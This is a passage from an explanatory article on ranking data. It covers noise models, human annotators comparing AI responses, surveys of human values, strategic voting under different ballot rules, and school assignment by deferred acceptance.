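The last factor is 1/2 because the other two responses are equally likely to appear in either order. If she knows only her favourite, the remaining three can appear in six orders, so the probability is 4/10 × 1/6, or 6.7%.

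The model estimates the size of each group and the values together, by finding the combination that best fits all the rankings, so nobody has to say which group they belong to. It can therefore use the lower ranks of careful people without letting random answers pull all the estimates towards zero. In the earlier example, where half the people tossed a coin for their last two places, the model would estimate how common the coin tosses were.

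However, the model still assumes that the careful part of each ranking has Gumbel noise. If that assumption is wrong, second choices can look too random even when everyone is careful, as they did in Yan and Yoo's example. The model may then wrongly place careful people in the group that cannot rank the whole list. The size of that group reliably measures ability only if the noise is modelled correctly.

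### How to tell careless ranking from the wrong noise

Hausman and Ruud's scales and Yan and Yoo's simulations are based on different models of how a person produces a ranking. In a random utility model, a person forms one set of totals and ranks the options by it, whereas in Hausman and Ruud's model the person forms a new set for each choice. Someone's preference between two options can therefore change from one rank to the next while both are still available, as Yan and Yoo (2019) point out in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*.

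One option is to drop the assumption about the shape of the noise. Hausman and Ruud tried an early method of this kind, which worked for features measured on a continuous scale, and found some signs that its estimates were stable across ranks. Yan and Yoo's 2019 method works more generally. It chooses the feature weights that put the most pairs of options in the same order as people did in their rankings.

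The method assumes only that the higher-valued of two options is more likely to be ranked above the other. With full rankings, this holds for a very wide range of noise distributions, including those behind the usual logit and probit models. Best choices require stricter assumptions, so full rankings are safer data for this method. The ordinary logit model, by contrast, can forecast first choices less accurately when lower ranks are added.

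Halving the error of this safer method takes about eight times as many people, compared with four times for the usual methods, although a smoothed version does better. The method also needs at least one feature, such as price, to vary continuously over a wide range. Because it estimates only the trade-offs between features, it can show whether people care about different things when they choose their third option than when they choose their first, but not whether all the values shrink together at the lower ranks.

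A simpler experiment would compare how people order two options within a ranking with how they choose when shown only those two. In the example with B, D and A, 69 of the 96 people rank D above A, which gives odds of 2.6 to 1. If another group saw only D and A, and formed their totals in the same way, the same share would choose D. This holds for any shape of noise, because the order of the same two totals determines both answers.

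Now suppose that half the people order their last two responses by tossing a coin. The odds of D over A in the rankings fall to 63 to 33, or 1.9 to 1, but the odds in the separate comparison stay at 2.6 to 1. With about 440 people in each group, the two results would differ by two standard errors. The main risk is that B's presence changes how people see D or A, for example because B and D are both usable letters. Shuffling the order of the options on the screen would be a further check, since people who fill in the lower ranks without thinking may copy that order.

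### Ranking compared with choosing

Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos (2008) compared people who ranked options with people who only chose one, using just the first place from each ranking so the answers were comparable. According to Schechter's summary, the two formats gave similar outcomes, and the differences in earlier studies came mostly from how researchers had designed the experiments. This suggests that asking for a full ranking doesn't distort people's first choice. But the comparison leaves out the lower ranks, so it can't show whether people filled them in carefully.

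People may also be careless because nothing depends on their answers. Lusk, Fields and Prevatt (2008) designed a ranking task with real consequences. After people rank the products, a lottery decides which one they receive or have to buy, and higher-ranked products have a better chance. With four products, the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from first place to last.

Swapping any two neighbouring products on the list moves 10 percentage points of probability from one to the other. People therefore have a reason to rank honestly at every place, including the last, but the incentive to be careful is small. If someone values one product a dollar more than the next, putting them in the wrong order costs 10 cents on average. The same mistake in a real choice of a single product would cost the whole dollar.

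Chang, Lusk and Norwood (2009) tested how well hypothetical choices, choices with real consequences and rankings with real consequences predicted retail sales of minced beef, flour and washing-up liquid. Both formats with real consequences predicted sales better than hypothetical choices did, and rankings did especially well. This is better evidence for rankings than stable estimates would be, because people can give consistent answers that do not match what they buy.

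Schechter's data show how that can happen. In 1999, at an open day at the University of California, Berkeley, 135 people looked at five apples and ranked them by how good they expected each to taste. Then they tasted a piece of each blindfolded and ranked them again. The table shows which apples came first and last.

| Apple | First by look | Last by look | First by taste | Last by taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
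| Granny Smith | 24% | 7% | 27% | 16% |
| Fuji | 16% | 12% | 30% | 13% |
| Golden Delicious | 10% | 14% | 8% | 31% |
| Jonagold | 43% | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| Red Delicious | 7% | 59% | 19% | 25% |

When people ranked the apples by appearance, they agreed more about the worst apple than about the best. The Red Delicious was a clear loser, which could not have happened if everyone had filled in last place at random. The bottom of the ranking therefore reflected a real expectation, but after people tasted the apples, the estimated value of the Red Delicious was no longer significantly below that of the Granny Smith. A better ranking technique would not have corrected the expectation, because people needed to taste the apples first.

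Schechter used a probit model but reports that a logit model gave quite similar values, so the assumed distribution of the noise sometimes makes little difference. She expected tiredness to be less of a problem than in most surveys, because people tasted five real apples instead of comparing long descriptions.

### Time and agreement when people judge text

Judging AI responses takes much more reading than ranking apples. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, asked six trained annotators to judge sets of five summaries. For 500 documents, the annotators named only the best summary. For another 500, they ranked the best summaries and chose how many to include. Three annotators judged the summaries for each document.

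Annotators took longer to rank the summaries than to choose only the best one, and when ranking, they agreed less about which was best. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was 0.59 for best choices and 0.46 for ranked lists. If chance agreement is one in five, two annotators chose the same best summary about 67% of the time with best choices and 57% with ranked lists.

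That result appears to contradict Caparrós and colleagues' finding that ranking leaves the first choice intact. But Gooding and colleagues changed the screen as well as the answer format. Annotators had used the old screen for six months, while the new one was unfamiliar and included a tool for highlighting words. For the last 100 annotations on the new screen, kappa rose to 0.52, so practice probably explains part of the difference. A fair test would use the same screen for both formats and give people equal practice with each.

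Gooding and colleagues also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting an answer. The number of changes was significantly related to how well annotators agreed. Developers could use this number to identify uncertain answers without asking people to judge the same text again.

When four responses are equally good, full rankings give more Fisher information per hour of work than top choices if each ranking takes less than about 2.6 times as long as a top choice. This limit is lower if the lower ranks are unreliable.

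| How people order their last two responses | Information from a ranking of four | Break-even time, relative to a best choice |
|---|---|---|
| As carefully as the others | 1.92 | 2.6 times |
| Half toss a coin | 1.54 | 2.1 times |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 1.42 | 1.9 times |

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows how common the coin tosses are. Even when the last two places are worthless, a ranking can take nearly twice as long as a best choice and still give as much information per minute, because the second place remains useful. People have to read all four responses in either format, so ranking may add only modest time when the responses are long. But if the last two places are worthless, a top-2 list gives the same information for less work.

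People do not always answer simpler questions more consistently. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computing course to judge AI responses. The annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 in one task, and in the other they saw two responses together and said which was better, or that neither was. The same people judged the same 720 pairs in both formats, and two people judged each pair.

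The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response in each pair had the higher score. Two annotators then gave the same verdict on 54% of the pairs, compared with 59% when they judged the pairs directly. The kappa values were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.40. This experiment gives little support for the view that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than ratings, which is why many developers prefer them. It did not include rankings, but sorting responses by their individual ratings produces a rough ranking, with one judgement per response instead of one per pair.

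Annotators often changed their minds between formats. Their two verdicts on a pair matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than the verdicts of two different people who compared the pair directly. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50, somewhat higher than between two people. Only about a quarter of the cases that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that how hard a judgement is depends more on the question than on the responses. If so, a developer can't find the hard cases in a ranking task by looking at where people disagreed in pairwise comparisons.

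## Surveys of human values: top goals, full rankings and best–worst answers

People's values affect how they judge cars, apples and summaries. Survey researchers also try to measure the values themselves, such as freedom, security or honesty. According to the European Social Survey (2023), they usually do this indirectly, by asking about attitudes to religion, politics or work. Some researchers ask about values directly. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people for their top two choices from a list, and the psychologist Milton Rokeach asked for a full ranking. More recently, researchers have used best–worst answers to measure a set of values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

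### Inglehart's first and second choices

Inglehart (2007) argued that people who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War took survival for granted, and that their values gradually changed politics as they replaced older generations. His best-known evidence comes from a short question, whose wording appears in GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*. Interviewers ask which of these goals for the country is most important in the long run, and which would be the person's second choice:

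- keeping order in the country
- letting the public have a greater say in what the government decides
- holding down prices
- safeguarding free speech

Inglehart called order and stable prices materialist goals, and the other two postmaterialist. Under the scoring rule in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, people who choose both materialist goals, in either order, count as materialists, those who choose both postmaterialist goals count as postmaterialists, and everyone else counts as mixed.

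Interviewers don't ask people to order the last two goals. The table shows what that order could change, with M standing for a materialist goal and P for a postmaterialist one. The last column gives the number of M and P pairs, out of four, in which the materialist goal ranks higher.

| Full ranking | Inglehart's type | Pairs won by materialist goals |
|---|---|---|
| M, M, P, P | Materialist | 4 |
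| M, P, M, P | Mixed | 3 |
| M, P, P, M | Mixed | 2 |
| P, M, M, P | Mixed | 2 |
| P, M, P, M | Mixed | 1 |
| P, P, M, M | Postmaterialist | 0 |

A materialist's last two goals are both postmaterialist, so their order can't affect the person's type. It would still show which freedom the person would give up first, a detail also missing from the top choices in Norton and Sutton. A mixed person's last two goals are one of each kind. Suppose two people both choose order first and more say in government second, but one then prefers stable prices and the other free speech. The first person ranks the materialist goal higher in three of the four pairs that match a materialist goal with a postmaterialist one, while the second person's pairs are tied. Asking for the third choice would therefore split the 16 mixed rankings, out of 24 possible, into 4 that lean materialist, 8 that are balanced and 4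 that lean postmaterialist.

The scoring rule also discards information. If all twelve top-2 lists are equally likely, converting a list to the person's type reduces the information from 3.58 bits to 1.25.

Davis and Davenport argued that the index was invalid because people's first and second choices were randomly related. Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, replied that the critics had made unwarranted assumptions about how the two choices should be related. A calculation with the Plackett–Luce model supports their reply. Suppose everyone gives each materialist goal a weight of 2 and each postmaterialist goal a weight of 1. Two-thirds of people will choose a materialist goal first, but only half of those will choose the other one second, because it now competes with two goals whose combined weight is also 2. Although everyone has the same materialist leaning,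 the index would classify 33% of them as materialist, 7% as postmaterialist and 60% as mixed, compared with 67% mixed if people answered at random.

### Whether forced choice creates the dimension

Inglehart also used a longer list of twelve goals, six materialist and six postmaterialist. He applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden scales that explain which answers go together. He found a single scale, with materialist goals at one end and postmaterialist goals at the other, and concluded that the two sets of values were in conflict.

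His critics objected that a ranking makes goals look opposed whatever people think. The ranks of four goals always add up to 10, so if the ranks of someone's two materialist goals add up to 3, the ranks of the other two must add up to 7. Across any group of people, the two totals therefore have a correlation of exactly −1, unless everyone has the same totals.

Individual goals are also affected. Suppose the ranks of k goals all have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. Since the sum of the ranks never changes, its variance is zero:

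kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = 0, so ρ = −1/(k − 1)

The correlation is −0.33 for four goals and −0.09 for twelve. Inglehart accepted that this was a problem but thought it minor in a list of twelve. It is minor for individual goals, but the totals for the two halves of the list have a correlation of −1, however long the list is.

Ratings don't have this constraint, but many people rate everything highly. *Ranking vs. Rating* (Hino and Imai, 2008) compared the two formats in Japan after the 2007 upper-house election. Earlier comparisons in the Netherlands and Australia had asked the same people to rate the goals and then rank them, so their ratings could influence their rankings. Hino and Imai instead randomly assigned each person to one format. One group picked the top two goals in each of three sets of four, then the top two and the least important of all twelve. The other group rated every goal on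 an eleven-point scale.

The rankings largely reproduced Inglehart's scale. All six postmaterialist goals fell on one side and four of the materialist goals on the other. The other two materialist goals, maintaining order and fighting crime, fell clearly on neither side. In the ratings, all twelve goals fell on the same side, because people who rated one goal highly tended to rate the others highly too.

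Hino and Imai then tried to correct both biases. For the ratings, they adjusted for each person's tendency to rate every goal higher or lower by the same amount. For the rankings, they estimated the scores people might have had in mind before ranking the goals. After these corrections, materialist and postmaterialist values were positively correlated in both formats, at 0.794 in the ratings and 0.418 in the rankings. Hino and Imai concluded that Inglehart's single scale was an artifact of ranking and of the way he analysed the rankings.

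The figure of 0.418 is weak evidence for this. Rankings don't reveal how highly a person values the goals overall, so they can't show whether people who care a lot about order also care a lot about free speech. The estimate relies on assumptions about which goals belong together. Hino and Imai also kept only complete and consistent answers, which left 522 rankings and 811 sets of ratings. If the groups started out similar in size, they excluded many more rankings than ratings, and the remaining groups may differ.

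"Artifact" is also too strong for the whole scale. A ranking guarantees that some goals will oppose others, but it doesn't determine which goals end up together. If people had ranked at random, the goals would not have sorted into roughly the two groups Inglehart predicted, so the rankings are some evidence that people's priorities follow his scale. But the rankings aren't evidence that postmaterialists think material security is unimportant, and the ratings suggest that postmaterialists value it.

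A better test compares people's choices across the three sets of four goals, each with two goals of each kind. A person's choices in one set don't restrict their choices in another, so any correlation between sets must come from the person. *Postmaterialism in world societies* applied this test to 42 societies surveyed in 1990–93. The correlations between sets were close to what random answers would produce, and in about three-quarters of the societies the answers didn't meet the criteria for a single dimension.

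This is a more serious problem for Inglehart, although the study set a demanding standard by expecting moderate to high correlations. Suppose half the population gives materialist goals twice the weight of postmaterialist ones, and the other half does the reverse. If materialists score 1, mixed people 0 and postmaterialists −1, the correlation between two sets would be only 0.18. It would reach 0.47 if the weights differed by a factor of four. Correlations near zero could therefore mean that the dimension doesn't exist, or that it exists but weakly influences noisy choices.

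### Ratings and rankings of the same qualities

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the formats using the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Respondents were asked about thirteen qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives detailed results for parents.

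The survey randomly assigned people to one of the two formats. In the ranking format, 655 parents named the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. These answers sort the qualities into five levels and show which quality a parent ranked higher in 55 of the 78 pairs. In the rating format, 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

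| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and judgement | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

The two formats put the qualities in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.966 between the two sets of averages. A researcher who only wants to know what parents value most on average could use either. But the ratings exaggerate support for the less popular qualities, because a parent can call all thirteen extremely important.

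The formats differed more in how they described individual parents. The rankings placed parents on a single scale from self-direction (including curiosity and good judgement) to conformity (including obedience and good manners). The ratings produced two separate scales with a correlation of +0.678, so parents who valued self-direction tended to value conformity as well. Hino and Imai later found the same difference between the formats in Japan.

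The researchers tested which format measured the contrast better by trying to predict it from parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings, where the researchers used the difference between the two scales. They concluded that rankings measured the contrast better.

Careless raters may account for some of that gap. According to Hino and Imai, Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* returned to the same survey and found that about a tenth of people had given all thirteen qualities the same rating. Removing these people brought the ratings closer to the rankings. However, some people may sincerely think that all thirteen qualities matter equally, and a ranking would make them invent an order. The advantage of rankings also may not hold for other values.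 Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argue in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are the more valid format.

### Rokeach's full rankings and their stable ends

Rokeach thought of a person's values as an ordered system, so he asked for complete rankings. His Value Survey has a list of 18 terminal values and a list of 18 instrumental values. Terminal values are conditions worth reaching, such as freedom or salvation, and instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being polite or courageous. Ranking one list gives the order of all 153 pairs of values in it and provides up to 52.5 bits of information, if people can order all 18 reliably.

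Hollen (1967) tested early versions with 12 values in each list in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a thesis that Rokeach supervised. At Michigan State University, 210 students ranked both lists, and again seven weeks later. The typical correlation between a student's first and second rankings was 0.65 for each list. Hollen calculated that a student who moved every value by three places would have a correlation of 0.62.

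Some values moved much further than others. The next table shows the median number of places a value moved, grouped by where the student first ranked it. The last column shows what the median would be if the second ranking were random.

| First rank | Terminal values | Instrumental values | Random second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
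| 11 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 5.5 |

Values at both ends of the ranking were far more stable than chance would produce, while those in the middle of the terminal list moved almost as much as they would at random. Students were told to pick the most important value, cross it off and repeat, so they reached the least important values last. They still placed those about as consistently as their favourites, which is evidence against the idea that people get more careless as they go down a list. Hollen suggests that values at the ends are further apart in a person's mind, which makes them easier to order.

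Salvation may explain much of the stability in the terminal list. It typically moved only 0.48 places, while the next most stable value moved 1.56. Both times, believers probably ranked it near the top and other students near the bottom. The instrumental list had no similar value, and its last place was less stable.

Hollen repeated the study with 218 students, after replacing some of the values and adding a short definition to each. He expected clearer wording to make the rankings more consistent, but the instrumental rankings became less consistent. He thought the definitions made every value sound good, so students had less reason to rank any of them low. He predicted that people would rank "disrespectful" and "cowardly" very reliably if they were on the list.

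The prediction points to a limit of Rokeach's method, since last place doesn't show what a person finds unacceptable. His lists contain only things that most people approve of, and the researchers had removed values that nearly everyone ranked high or low. The value in last place is therefore usually the least important of several good things. By contrast, Maria's low ranking of the response that advises a lie would show a developer what she finds unacceptable.

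### Best–worst answers and Schwartz's values

If people are sure of the top and bottom of their ranking but not the middle, researchers can ask for only the best and worst options. With m options, the best beats m − 1 others and the worst loses to m − 1 others. Both counts include the best–worst pair, so the answer settles 2m − 3 pairs, which is 5 of 6 for four options and 9 of 15 for six. Researchers usually show people many small sets of options and combine the answers, a method called best–worst scaling.

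Soutar (2021) gives the usual score for an option:

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to +1 and counts a best choice and a worst choice as equally strong evidence about the same underlying value. A score of 0 can mean that a person never picked the option, or that they picked it as best and worst equally often.

In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere tried the best–worst method on Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, security, tradition and benevolence. In Schwartz's theory, these values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. His own survey asks people to rate 57 items from −1 to 7. Respondents first choose the most important item, then the one most opposed to their principles, which they can rate −1. Unlike Rokeach's lists, Schwartz's survey lets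 people reject a value outright.

Lee and colleagues randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to one of two survey formats. In one group, 202 people rated values. In the other, 404 people saw eleven sets of values and chose the most and least important guiding principle in each. Both groups put benevolence first and power last. However, four values had the same average rating, 4.36, while their best–worst scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.18.

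The best–worst answers also fitted Schwartz's circle better. The order of the values around the circle had a correlation of 0.99 with the order he predicted, compared with 0.73 for his ratings. But this comparison is biased towards the best–worst format. Each set adds one best choice and one worst choice, so a person's scores always add up to zero. This forces negative correlations, as a ranking does and ratings do not, which makes it easier to fit a circle in which opposite values must conflict.

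A comparison with everyday behaviour suggests that most of the advantage of best–worst scores over raw ratings comes from removing people's habit of rating everything highly. Lee and colleagues asked people how often they did twenty things, two for each value, and checked whether each value was related to its own two behaviours. The raw ratings had 86 significant correlations with behaviours for other values, and the best–worst scores had 28. Adjusting the ratings for each person's average reduced their count to 20.

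The questionnaire with best–worst answers took 12 minutes less on average, but it replaced 57 separate ratings with eleven sets. However, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best–worst answers about text take about 4.5 times as long as category labels. Comparing chatbot responses will probably be closer to this slower case, since people have to read every response in a set before choosing.

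Later work supports using best–worst answers to study values. Lee, Sneddon, Schwartz and colleagues extended the format to Schwartz's refined list of 19 values. Their paper *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, of 784, 439 and 383 people, that support the theory. In research on tourists, Lee, Soutar and colleagues found that ratings and best–worst answers divided people into very similar groups (*Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists’ Activities*).

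### Whether best and worst choices reflect the same values

The best–worst score would be misleading if people chose the best option by one standard and the worst by another. For example, someone might choose freedom as best because the idea appeals to them, but morality as worst because they dislike the people who campaign for it.

*Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) provides an indirect check. Before the 2006 American midterm elections, 812 people judged five values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They saw all ten possible sets of three and named the most and least important value in each. Naming the best and worst of three gives their full order, so each person compared every pair of values three times. After the election, 652 people ranked all five values from the top down.

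For 69.6% of people, the majority verdicts on the ten pairs formed a complete order. Independent coin tosses would produce a complete order only 12% of the time (120 of the 1,024 possible patterns). The typical correlation between a person's order from the sets of three and their later ranking was 0.70. Half of the answers about the sets were worst choices, so agreement this strong would be unlikely if worst choices followed very different values from best choices.

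But about 12% of people had a negative correlation between the two, which Jacoby attributes mainly to measurement error. The check can't distinguish such errors from a real difference between choosing and rejecting. A direct test would estimate each value twice, once from the "most important" answers and once from the "least important" answers, and compare the two estimates.

In Jacoby's data, about 23% of people preferred morality to all four other values, while 26% preferred all four others to morality. Counting only first choices would show that morality was fairly popular, but not that it was also one of the values people most often put last.

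### Asking from the top or from the bottom

Even if people use the same values throughout, it matters which end of the ranking they start from, as it did for Maria. Suppose freedom has a weight of 4 for someone, and equality and social order have a weight of 1 each. If the person picks the best value first, freedom comes top with probability

4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.667

If the person instead starts by removing the least important value, the weights are inverted, to 1/4 for freedom and 1 for each of the others. Freedom comes top if it survives both rounds:

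(1 + 1) / (1/4 + 1 + 1) × 1 / (1/4 + 1) = 0.889 × 0.8 = 0.711

In both cases, freedom ranks above equality 80% of the time and above social order 80% of the time. The cases differ only in how often it ranks above both at once.

| Place of freedom | Ranking from the top | Ranking from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| Second | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Third | 6.7% | 11.1% |

A person who ranks from the bottom is more likely to put freedom first and more likely to put it last. Researchers could test for this effect by randomly assigning people to rank from the top or from the bottom. With these weights, about 170 people in each group would be enough for the shares who put freedom second to differ by two standard errors.

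The best–worst score avoids the problem when each set has three options. The first-place option beats two others, the middle one wins once and loses once, and the last-place one loses to two. The score is therefore half the difference between an option's pairwise wins and losses, which are the same in both directions. In this example, freedom's expected score is 0.667 − 0.067 = 0.60 from the top and 0.711 − 0.111 = 0.60 from the bottom. With four options, the two scores can differ. Maria's response C, which has a weight of 1 against 4, 3 and 2, has an expected score of −0.45 from the top and −0.43 from the bottom.

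## Elections, school assignment and online votes: who gains by misreporting

A voter or a parent choosing schools might gain a lot by giving a false ranking, because their answers affect what they get, while someone who ranks freedom and equality for a survey researcher gains little. When people can gain by misreporting, their rankings reflect both what they value and what they expect others to do.

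In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule never uses chance and allows at least three options to win, then either the same person always decides the result or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Asking for less than a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard's wider version of the theorem covers every kind of ballot and shows that the best way to vote sometimes depends on how other people vote.

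The theorem does not show how often people could gain by misreporting, how much, or whether they know enough about other voters to try. It also assumes that people may hold any ranking. If the options are letter lengths and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, a rule that picks the middle ideal gives nobody a reason to lie. Nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options either.

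### Abandoning a favourite and burying a rival

Suppose 100 people vote on three of the responses to Maria's question, and the response with the most first-place votes wins. Maria is in the smallest group of voters.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, D, B |
| 35 | D, B, A |
| 25 | B, D, A |

If everyone honestly names their favourite, the vague response A wins with 40 votes, although 60 people like it least. If six people in Maria's group name their second choice, D, instead of their favourite, B, then D beats A by 41 to 40 and the six avoid their last choice.

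Full rankings can remove the need to misreport. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, repeating this until one option is left. In the example, B is eliminated, its 25 ballots go to D, and D beats A by 60 to 40 without anyone misreporting.

With slightly different numbers, voters can also gain by abandoning their favourite under instant runoff. Suppose 42 people put A first, 30 share Maria's ranking of B, D, A, and 28 put D first. D is eliminated, its ballots split evenly between the other two, and A beats B by 56 to 44. If two people in Maria's group put D first, B is eliminated instead and D beats A by 58 to 42.

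The other common tactic, which voting theorists call burying, is to rank a strong rival lower than one honestly would. It works only if the voting rule gives weight to lower ranks. Suppose people now rank all four responses, which get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Maria and 47 others rank them B, D, A, C, and the other 52 people rank them D, B, A, C.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
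|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 100 | 248 | 0 | 252 | D |
| Three of Maria's group put D last | 103 | 248 | 3 | 246 | B |
| Both groups put their rival last | 200 | 144 | 100 | 156 | A |

Three people can change the winner by misreporting. But if everyone does the same, the two good letters cancel each other out and A wins, although all 100 people rank it third.

Best–worst answers also allow burying. If each response's score is the number of people who name it best minus the number who name it worst, D beats B by 52 to 48 when everyone answers honestly. Five people in Maria's group could make B win by naming D as worst instead of C, the response that advises lying.

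Voters can't bury a candidate when they report only their top choice. Burying also doesn't help under instant runoff, because the rule ignores the ranks below B on Maria's ballot unless B is eliminated. Full rankings are therefore open to burying only under some rules, such as those that award points for each place.

### What a random draw costs

Electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, which keeps expected distortion below 3, also removes both tactics. Maria's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then whoever she named wins, so she should name B. She gains nothing by burying D, because only first choices count.

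Under this rule, however, an unpopular option can win, as A could among Borda's voters, while a compromise that everyone ranks second cannot. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, no other rule treats voters equally, never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option, and ensures that no voter can gain by misreporting.

A rule that sometimes picks such an option can make use of full rankings. For example, a developer could draw two responses at random and choose the one that most people rank higher. Any pair could decide the result, so people have a reason to rank every response honestly, as they did in the product experiments with lotteries. In the example with 48 and 52 people, D would win half the time, B a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. A wins when it is drawn with C, even though everyone prefers both B and D to it.

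### How often voters could gain

Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, estimated how often real voters face such a choice, which small examples can't show. They used 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters. For each voter, they compared the expected benefit of an honest ballot with that of the best possible ballot, under both instant runoff and plurality. In plurality, voters name one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. They varied how well voters could predict the result and how many other people voted strategically.

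When voters had fairly precise expectations and few others voted strategically, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The difference was larger when voters were less certain and more people voted strategically. When expectations were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain under instant runoff than under plurality, but they gained less. Opportunities under instant runoff tended to disappear when voters were less certain or when others also voted strategically.

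The estimates measure what a perfectly calculating voter could gain, but real voters may not find the best ballot. Some supporters of instant runoff argue that its complexity will make people give up on strategy and vote honestly. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested that claim in a laboratory and found that complexity did make strategic voting harder, but people tended to use a rule of thumb instead of voting honestly. A confusing rule can therefore reduce well-planned false ballots without making the rankings reflect what people want more accurately.

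### How the length of a ballot changes the winner

Many elections limit how many candidates a voter may rank. With a limit of one, instant runoff becomes plurality voting. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2022) reports limits of three in Oakland, four in Alaska and five in New York City, while voters in Maine may rank every candidate. After running Utah's first instant-runoff election, one official recommended a limit of three or five because longer ballots confused voters.

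Limiting how many candidates voters can rank can change who wins, even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose that, of nine voters, four put A first, three put B first, and two rank D first and B second. If the ballot has room for one choice, A wins with four votes. If it has room for two, D is eliminated, its two ballots pass to B, and B beats A by five to four.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that with k candidates, changing how many of them voters can rank can produce up to k − 1 different winners, even if voters' preferences stay the same. With four candidates, 24 voters are enough to produce three different winners. When the researchers shortened the ballots from 168 real elections, most of which had used instant runoff, the winner depended on ballot length in a quarter of them, but only one election had three different winners. In simulations where voters and candidates were placed along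 a single political spectrum, ballots that ranked more than half of the candidates almost always produced the same winner as full rankings.

The analysis assumes that people list their honest favourites at every ballot length, but voters may adapt to a short ballot. In the example with nine voters, D's two supporters could name B when the ballot has only one place, and B would then win at both lengths. Strategic voting can therefore offset some of the harm from a short ballot, but the first choices then understate support for D.

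Some voters rank fewer candidates than the ballot allows. All 168 elections had some incomplete rankings. Once every candidate a voter ranked has been eliminated, that ballot no longer affects the count. Tomlinson and colleagues treat voters as indifferent between the candidates they leave out, but voters may also stop because they know too little about the rest or don't want to help any of them.

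Elections to Australia's House of Representatives require voters to number every candidate, so that ballots don't run out of preferences during the count. But voters may not have an opinion about every candidate. Some number the candidates from the top of the page to the bottom, which Australians call a donkey vote. A researcher who treated those numbers as preferences would mistake the printed order for the voters' values.

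### Why long lists make honesty safe in school assignment

School assignment is a clearer test than an election because each pupil gets their own result and researchers can often see who was eligible for which school. Many cities ask families to rank schools, then assign pupils using a method called deferred acceptance. *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) gives an example with four pupils and three schools; the names used here are added.

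| Pupil | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | Hill, Park, Lake |
| Ben | Park, Hill, Lake |
| Cara | Park, Hill, Lake |
| Dan | Hill, Lake, Park |

Each school has a fixed number of seats and ranks the pupils by priority, for example by distance or grades.

| School | Seats | Priority, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan |
| Hill | 2 | Cara, Dan, Ann, Ben |
| Lake | 1 | Dan, Ann, Ben, Cara |

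Deferred acceptance then works as follows.

1. Ann and Dan apply to Hill, which holds a seat for each of them. Ben and Cara apply to Park, which holds its seat for Ben and rejects Cara.
2. Cara applies to Hill. She and Dan have the highest priority there, so Hill rejects Ann.
3. Ann applies to Park, which takes her and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Hill, which rejects him.
5. Ben applies to Lake, which has a free seat. Nobody is left to place, so all the offers become final.

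Students can safely rank schools honestly because no offer is final until the end. Cara lost nothing by trying Park first, since Hill still gave her a seat ahead of Ann. Under an older method that Boston once used, every seat given in a round is final. Hill would have given both its seats to Ann and Dan before Cara applied, and she would have ended up at Lake, her last choice. To get into Hill, she would have had to rank it first, even though she preferred Park.

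Deferred acceptance makes it safe for students to report their true preferences, but it can rule out swaps that both students would want. Ann ends up at Park and Cara at Hill, although each would prefer the other's school. They can't swap because Ben also wants Park and has a higher priority there than Cara.

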